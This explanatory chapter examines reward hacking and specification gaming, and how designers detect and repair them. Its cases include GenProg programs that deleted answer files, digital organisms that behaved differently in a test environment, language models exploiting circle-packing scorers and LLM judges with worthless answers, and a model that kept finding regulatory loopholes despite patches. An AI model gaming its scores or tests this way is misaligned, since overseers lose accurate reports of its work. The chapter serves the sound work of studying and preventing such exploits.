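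Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models exploit tests more often. Ishibashi and colleagues found that they did when the task was to fit 26 circles into a square and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. In *Kevin*, a small model that could seldom write a correct kernel exploited the tests frequently, and the researchers chose a stronger model partly to avoid this.

Both results could be right, because a weak model may exploit faults when it has no other way to score, and a strong model may find faults that a weak one would miss. The circle-packing agents could also read and edit files, which gave a capable model more to exploit. Running several models on the same tasks, at several levels of difficulty, would help to separate these effects.

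## Checking high scores and repairing the measure

A high score shows that a candidate satisfies the measure. To find out whether it also does the task, a designer can follow this procedure:

1. Watch the best candidates run.
2. Treat any sudden jump in score as a warning, and trace its cause.
3. Score the best candidates again on a measure that the search never used.
4. After each repair, run the search again and repeat the other checks.

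### From a suspicious score to its cause

Krčah discovered his upturned poles by watching them, after their scores had suggested a nearly tenfold improvement in jumping. When the candidates are programs, the designer has to read their code or output instead. Lehman and colleagues describe several cases from GenProg, an evolutionary system that repairs faulty programs and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. In one, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order, though the researchers could have seen the problem by looking at a single output.

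Some results need to be checked by an expert. Marc Schoenauer's team used an evolutionary search to infer the layout of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. The layouts scored very well on a standard geological criterion, and the team was delighted. An expert then saw that they showed chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, and said that nobody with any experience of seismic data could accept them.

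In another GenProg experiment, many programs suddenly got perfect scores after several generations, although they were still broken. One program had deleted the files of correct answers, and without those files the test gave full marks to the others too. Most of the programs with perfect scores had done nothing unusual, so reading one of them might not have revealed the cause. When many scores jump together, the designer should find the candidate that ran just before the jump and check whether it changed anything the others share.

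A jump in score can also point to a fault outside the candidate solutions. Nobody could find a bug in the evolutionary algorithm that produced Feldt's aircraft controllers, so people suspected the physics simulator, which contained the overflow error.

It helps to work out the highest possible score in advance. Take the 26-circle task, in a square with sides of 1, where the score is the sum of the radii. The circles cannot overlap, so their areas add up to at most 1. For a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are the same size, so it cannot exceed

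√(26/π) ≈ 2.88.

A score of 3 must be an error. But a false score of 2.7 would pass this check, even though the best known packings score about 2.636.

Some jumps in score reflect real improvement. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a version of the HalfCheetah robot that learned to cartwheel and beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. The designer would have to fix the simulator and run the robot again to learn how much of the gain was real.

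### A measure the search never saw

The second measure should record something that the first one leaves out, or use different test conditions. Sims's clearance measure, for example, would have given Krčah's poles a score of about zero.

Changing the order of the items in a test can be enough to repair it. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that learned during their lifetimes which objects were safe to eat. They randomised which objects were safe in each generation, so evolution could not build in the answers. But Lehman and colleagues report that some high-scoring networks ignored most of their sensory input. Food and poison had always alternated, so a network could score well by treating each object as the opposite of the last. Putting the objects in random order solved the problem. The same change would also have worked as a second test, because a network that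 alternates does no better than chance on a random sequence.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies of language models, describes a similar pattern in benchmarks and in training, where selection can expose a mismatch between a score and an independently measured target. To reveal the mismatch, the second measure has to stay independent of the search. If the designer removes candidates that fail it and lets the survivors reproduce, it becomes part of the objective, and the search may find candidates that satisfy both measures without doing the task.

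Charles Ofria ran into this problem with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves. He wanted to study how they coped with mutations, without letting them copy any faster. After each mutation, he measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates in the main population still began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

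Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. This helped, but some tasks sped up copying, and the organisms evolved to perform those tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and could copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

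Correcting the measure and rerunning the search doesn't always work. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and they supplied a well-tested model of the forces between the atoms. The search put every atom at the same point in space, which is physically impossible but had a very low energy in the model. The physicists changed the model to prevent this, and the next search found more low-energy arrangements that broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

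A model of atomic forces can be accurate for ordinary arrangements of atoms and meaningless for extreme ones. The search wasn't limited to ordinary arrangements, so the physicists could infer little from the model's earlier success about how well it would work as an objective.

### Vesper's checking agent

A program-writing search can produce far more candidates than a person can read. Ishibashi and colleagues automated part of the inspection in Vesper, a system they described in May 2026. After Vesper scores a new program, a separate language-model agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluation. Vesper removes flagged programs before it chooses parents, because an exploit with an enormous score could otherwise become a parent of much of the next generation.

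The tests of Vesper used the 26-circle problem, with two runs per setting and a fixed budget of 40 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In some settings, the agents writing the programs could consult a database of earlier attempts.

| Model writing the programs | Database | Flagged as exploits | Best score with the check | Best score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 26 of 338 (7.8%) | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
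| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 92 of 568 (16.6%) | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0 of 101 | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0 of 87 | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

The counts are averages over two runs, so the percentages don't match them exactly. The last column leaves out scores above 3, which the researchers removed afterwards. Before that, the larger model's highest score without the check was above 10 billion.

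The check kept these absurd scores out of the results, but it did not raise the best valid score in any row. According to the paper's text, the larger model did better with the check, but the paper's table does not support this. The text also reports that 29 of 352 programs were flagged, while the table lists 26 of 338. With only two runs per setting, the small differences in score are not strong evidence either way.

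On this problem, a cut-off at 3 worked as well as the checking agent. But a cut-off is much harder to choose when nobody knows the best possible score, so a checker that reads the code could be more useful in those cases.

The smaller model scored lower with the check. Ishibashi and colleagues explain that checking used part of the budget, leaving less for generating programs. But the number of programs fell only from 110 to 101 without the database and from 90 to 87 with it, so chance may also have contributed.

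The smaller model did the checking in every setting, so it was checking its own programs when it flagged none of them. Its unchecked runs never produced an impossible score, which suggests that it found no gross exploits, but it may have found subtle ones that the checker missed.

The paper gives no rates for false alarms or missed exploits, and both matter. Suppose 80 of 1,000 programs are exploits, and a checker catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the honest programs. It removes 72 exploits and 46 honest programs, and misses eight exploits. Those eight may do more harm than losing the 46 honest programs, because selection by score favours them. It is still worth having a person read the few highest-scoring programs that pass.

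### Repairs and their costs

The most direct repair is to close the loophole. GenProg's sorting test could also require the output to contain every number from the input. In another project, the researchers limited the processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used almost no processor time. A limit on elapsed time would catch these programs. Lehman and colleagues report that in all the GenProg cases, changing the score or forbidding certain behaviours eventually led to properly repaired programs.

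Closing a loophole fixes only a fault the designer has found, and the designer must run the search again after each fix. A fix can also rule out good solutions, as a ban on flipping bricks might have done in DeepMind's stacking task.

A designer can instead add a term to the score. In Sims's ten-second test, a falling column gains 0.05 metres per second for each metre of height. A penalty of 0.06 per metre would make extra height a disadvantage, so a 10-metre column would score −0.1. But the penalty applies to walkers too. A 2-metre creature walking at 0.8 metres per second would score 0.68, and a half-metre creature walking at 0.72 would score 0.69. The slower walker would win, which is a mistake if the designer cares only about walking speed.

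Skalse and colleagues use a cleaning robot to show how the choice of terms can go wrong. The robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's ranking of two sets of clean rooms, although it sometimes gives a tie where the owner has a preference. A score that counts only the attic can reverse the owner's ranking, because it places cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

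The weights also matter. If the owner values the rooms at 1, 1.5 and 2, a score of 1 per room never reverses the owner's order of preference. If the last room is worth 3 instead, the score reverses that order in one case, because the first two rooms together score 2 and the last room alone scores 1, but the owner values the first two at only 2.5. A designer therefore needs to know roughly how important each part of the task is, as well as which parts to include.

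Using several objectives, as novelty search with local competition does, avoids fixed weights. But it can leave too many unbeaten candidates to sort through. If 300 candidates have unrelated scores, on average about 6 are unbeaten with two objectives, 21 with three and 84 with five. An exploit may also survive because no other candidate beats it on one objective. For instance, the tallest falling column would stay in the population because of its speed, however badly it did on everything else.

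People can then choose among the survivors, or from a grid of varied candidates, but this takes time. Watching each of the roughly 13,000 gaits in the six-legged robot's grid for ten seconds would take 36 hours. People can also misjudge what they see. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object, but got a high score from a learned reward by placing itself between the object and the camera. A person watching the same view might have made the same mistake.

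The remaining option is to limit how far the search optimises the score. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a rule that stops training before the true reward can start to fall. The rule worked in every case tested, but it was cautious, and stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment's size and type. The loss tended to be smaller when the training reward was close to the true one.

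A designer can also finish the search but pick at random from a top fraction of the candidates instead of taking the highest scorer. This method, called a quantilizer, is one of the alternatives that Skalse and colleagues list. In the earlier example where 1 per cent of candidates were unintended, a random choice from those scoring above 2 would be better on average than one from those scoring above 4. The designer gives up the best intended candidates to lower the chance of picking an exploit, and still has to decide how large the top fraction should be.

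### Does patching ever end?

Ofria's repairs and GenProg's eventually worked, while the physicists gave up after two attempts. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested patching more systematically in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems covering subjects such as airline tickets and bankruptcy. For 32 of these, they took real regulations and removed amendments that had closed known loopholes. The other 40, half of them set in fictional worlds, had planted loopholes.

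In each round of training, a language model read the rules and the scoring system, then wrote plans for earning a high score, without being told to look for loopholes. A second language model translated each plan into actions from a fixed list and worked out the result. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the training system wrote a patch in plain language and added it to the rules. Training then continued, and any plan that violated a patch earned nothing.

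On the 32 real regulations, the trained model found loopholes matching 61 per cent of the removed amendments. A model given the growing list of patches but no further training matched 43 per cent. In the airline case, one plan matched nine of the ten removed amendments by combining several tricks, including buying a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and getting off at the stopover.

These runs used ten rounds of training. Liu and colleagues extended five of them to 100 rounds:

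| Rule system | Loopholes found | Round with the best score | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 1 | 0% |

The model kept finding new loopholes throughout the 100 rounds. Liu and colleagues conclude that patching and exploitation can continue indefinitely. Many patches addressed a plan's wording rather than what made it work, so later plans often used the same trick in language that sounded more compliant.

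The last column complicates this conclusion, because in four of the five systems the patches blocked every plan the model tried in the final round. One round is not enough to show that no loopholes remained. Rules that block every exploit can also block honest plans, so a designer would need to check that an honest plan could still pass.

When Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the scoring system by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of them. The researchers also tried several limits on training in three of the rule systems. The most effective limit made the model's plans less varied and reduced the share of amendments matched from 70 to 57 per cent, or by about four amendments out of 30 if each system had ten, as the reported figures suggest. Other settings made little difference, and some gave higher figures than training with no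 limit.

When Liu and colleagues asked the model whether its own plans were exploitative, it flagged only 37 per cent of the loopholes it had found. This is a reason to use a different model as the checker, although they didn't test whether one would do better.

The experiment used only simulations, in which language models stood in for institutions and judged most of the results. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 93 of 100 sampled matches. The experiment is good evidence that training can adapt to patches, but weaker evidence about how long real rules would keep working.

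### Predicting the first loophole

If a designer cannot close every loophole, it would help to know which one a search will find first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* by training a small language model to solve mathematics problems. Another language model, the judge, compared each answer with the correct one and supplied the reward. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a single opening bracket or the words "Thought process:".

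Lyu and colleagues predicted that the first loophole would depend on two quantities they could measure before training: how often the model produced a worthless answer of a given kind, p, and how often the judge accepted it, a. With 256 answers per training step, the expected number of rewards is

exposure = 256 × p × a.

Suppose the model gives one kind of worthless answer 4 per cent of the time and the judge accepts half of them. The exposure is about 5 rewards per step. Suppose the model gives a second kind only 0.3 per cent of the time, but the judge accepts 90 per cent of them. The exposure is then about 0.7 rewards per step. The judge's error rate is higher for the second kind, but the model should exploit the first kind sooner.

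The untrained model almost never gave such answers, so the researchers added 14 kinds of them to its earlier training data in controlled amounts. They then ran 36 main experiments with seven judges. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 experiments, and in all 12 the first loophole it used was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that loophole in six of the 12, and the model's own rate alone identified it in two.

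All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The training method rescales rewards within a group of answers, as in *Kevin*, so a success counts for more when it is rare. With eight answers per group and a share q of them accepted, an accepted answer has a rescaled reward of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

This is about 1.9 when q is 20 per cent, roughly the acceptance rate on the hard problems, and about 0.7 when q is 64 per cent, roughly the rate on the easy ones. On a hard problem, an exploit may be the only answer in its group that receives any reward.

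In four further runs, the researchers simulated a patch by rejecting every answer of one kind. Exposure correctly predicted the first loophole in three of the four runs, while the acceptance rate alone predicted it in none. In two of the runs, they blocked the kind of answer that the judge accepted most often, and the model exploited the same loophole as before. When they blocked the loophole that the model had exploited first, exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later in a 300-step run.

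A designer with limited time should therefore measure both quantities and start with the loophole that has the highest exposure. This method can only rank loopholes that someone has thought to measure. It also doesn't fully predict what happens later, since in several runs a different loophole with a higher acceptance rate replaced the first one. The study covered one small model, with known loopholes that the researchers had made more common. No exploitation appeared in the three main runs without added answers.

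### When one reward can stand in for another

Patching would be unnecessary if the designer could write a score that never pointed the wrong way. Skalse and colleagues asked when such a score exists. Let J₁(π) be the true expected return of a policy π, and J₂(π) its expected return under the score that the search uses. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

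J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π′ to π would raise the score and lower the true value. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. Ties are allowed, so the score may stay the same when the true value rises, but it must never be higher for the worse policy.

For example, suppose a robot should travel as far as possible towards a flag 3 metres away, but it scores 1 for reaching the flag and 0 otherwise.

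| Policy | True value (metres travelled) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: reaches the flag | 3 | 1 |
| B: stops after 2 metres | 2 | 0 |
| C: stays at the start | 0 | 0 |

If these are the only three policies, the rewards are unhackable. B and C get the same score, but no policy scores higher than a better one. Adding a fourth policy that tosses a coin at the start of each run to choose between A and C makes the rewards hackable. Its average score of 0.5 is higher than B's score, but its average true value is 1.5, compared with 2 for B.

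Their main theorem generalises this example. It applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to any set that contains some policy and every policy close enough to it. On such a set, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically, or if one gives every policy the same value. One such set contains all policies that may choose actions at random. Another contains all policies within ε of the best score, so considering only high-scoring policies does not avoid the problem.

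The theorem holds because the expected return is a weighted sum. If F(s, a) is the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s, counting later times for less, then

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a).

Each reward therefore defines an arrow that points in the direction of the change to F that raises its return fastest. If both arrows have length 1 and the angle between them is θ, a small change to F in the direction of the score's arrow minus the true reward's arrow raises the score in proportion to 1 − cos θ and lowers the true return by the same amount. So unless θ is zero, some small change in behaviour raises the score and worsens the true result.

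Such changes may be rare. Let θ be the angle between the direction that raises the score fastest and the direction that raises the true return fastest. A small change in a random direction raises one return and lowers the other with probability θ/180°, which is under 6 per cent when θ is 10 degrees. A search that moves in the direction that raises the score fastest also raises the true return, as long as θ is below 90 degrees. The true return can start to fall later, when the search reaches a limit on what is possible and has to turn. This is one reason early stopping can work.

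The theorem therefore does not predict that a search will find a bad policy. In the flag example, the policy with the highest score is also the best one, so a search that finds it does no harm. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, and that a hackable reward is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts good behaviours with low scores, which a search may never encounter.

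They proved that any finite set of policies has an unhackable score that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. The result fails if the values of F for all the policies lie on a single line, a small gap that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects. The guarantee has limited practical use because a designer would need to know the true reward to construct the score, and usually cannot list in advance the policies a search will try.

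The 2026 paper also extends the theory from faulty scores to faulty simulators. It finds that, on large sets of policies, two simulators will almost unavoidably rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. With simulators, even a finite set of policies offers no general guarantee against this. A perfect measuring rule would therefore not have protected Sims from the errors in his simulated water.

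### Better measures or less optimisation?

Skalse and colleagues conclude that to prevent reward hacking, designers must restrict the possible policies, control the optimisation, or stop optimising rewards altogether. On this view, a designer who keeps improving the score is pursuing a standard that almost no score can meet. The over-optimisation curves of Gao and colleagues support this conclusion, since even the larger reward models did not remove the gap between the learned score and the gold score. SocioHack also supports it, since the model kept working around the patches.

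One reason to improve the measure is that stopping a search early does not prevent exploits that appear early. Feldt's controllers reached nearly perfect scores almost immediately, so stopping sooner would not have avoided the overflow. In SocioHack, limits on training mostly slowed the discovery of loopholes. Liu and colleagues argue that such limits do not change what the training rewards. They call for patches that remove the mechanism behind an exploit and for independent review of outcomes. When the measure is sound, stopping early also gives up real improvements.

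Work on better measures can aim for less than a score that is right about every policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which calls the definition of Skalse and colleagues "particularly strict", proves that its repaired reward is unhackable on a set containing only a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward. This gives no assurance about other policies, but it addresses whether to replace the current policy with the new one, a question designers often face.

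The better remedy depends on whether the designer can write down the real requirement. A program can check exactly whether a list is sorted and complete, or whether 26 circles overlap. Once such a check is correct, the score matches the goal, so the theorem gives no reason to limit the search, and stopping early only misses good solutions. After Georgiev and colleagues repaired their graph score in this way, further search led to the correct curve.

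A learned model of human preferences is different, because nobody can write down the exact requirement it stands for. More data can improve the model, but it will still disagree with people in some cases, and a strong search can find them. It makes more sense to limit the optimisation and use fresh human judgements to decide when to stop. Most targets for walking and jumping are somewhere in between. Their designers can repair the faults they find, but should still pause the search to watch the creatures before continuing.
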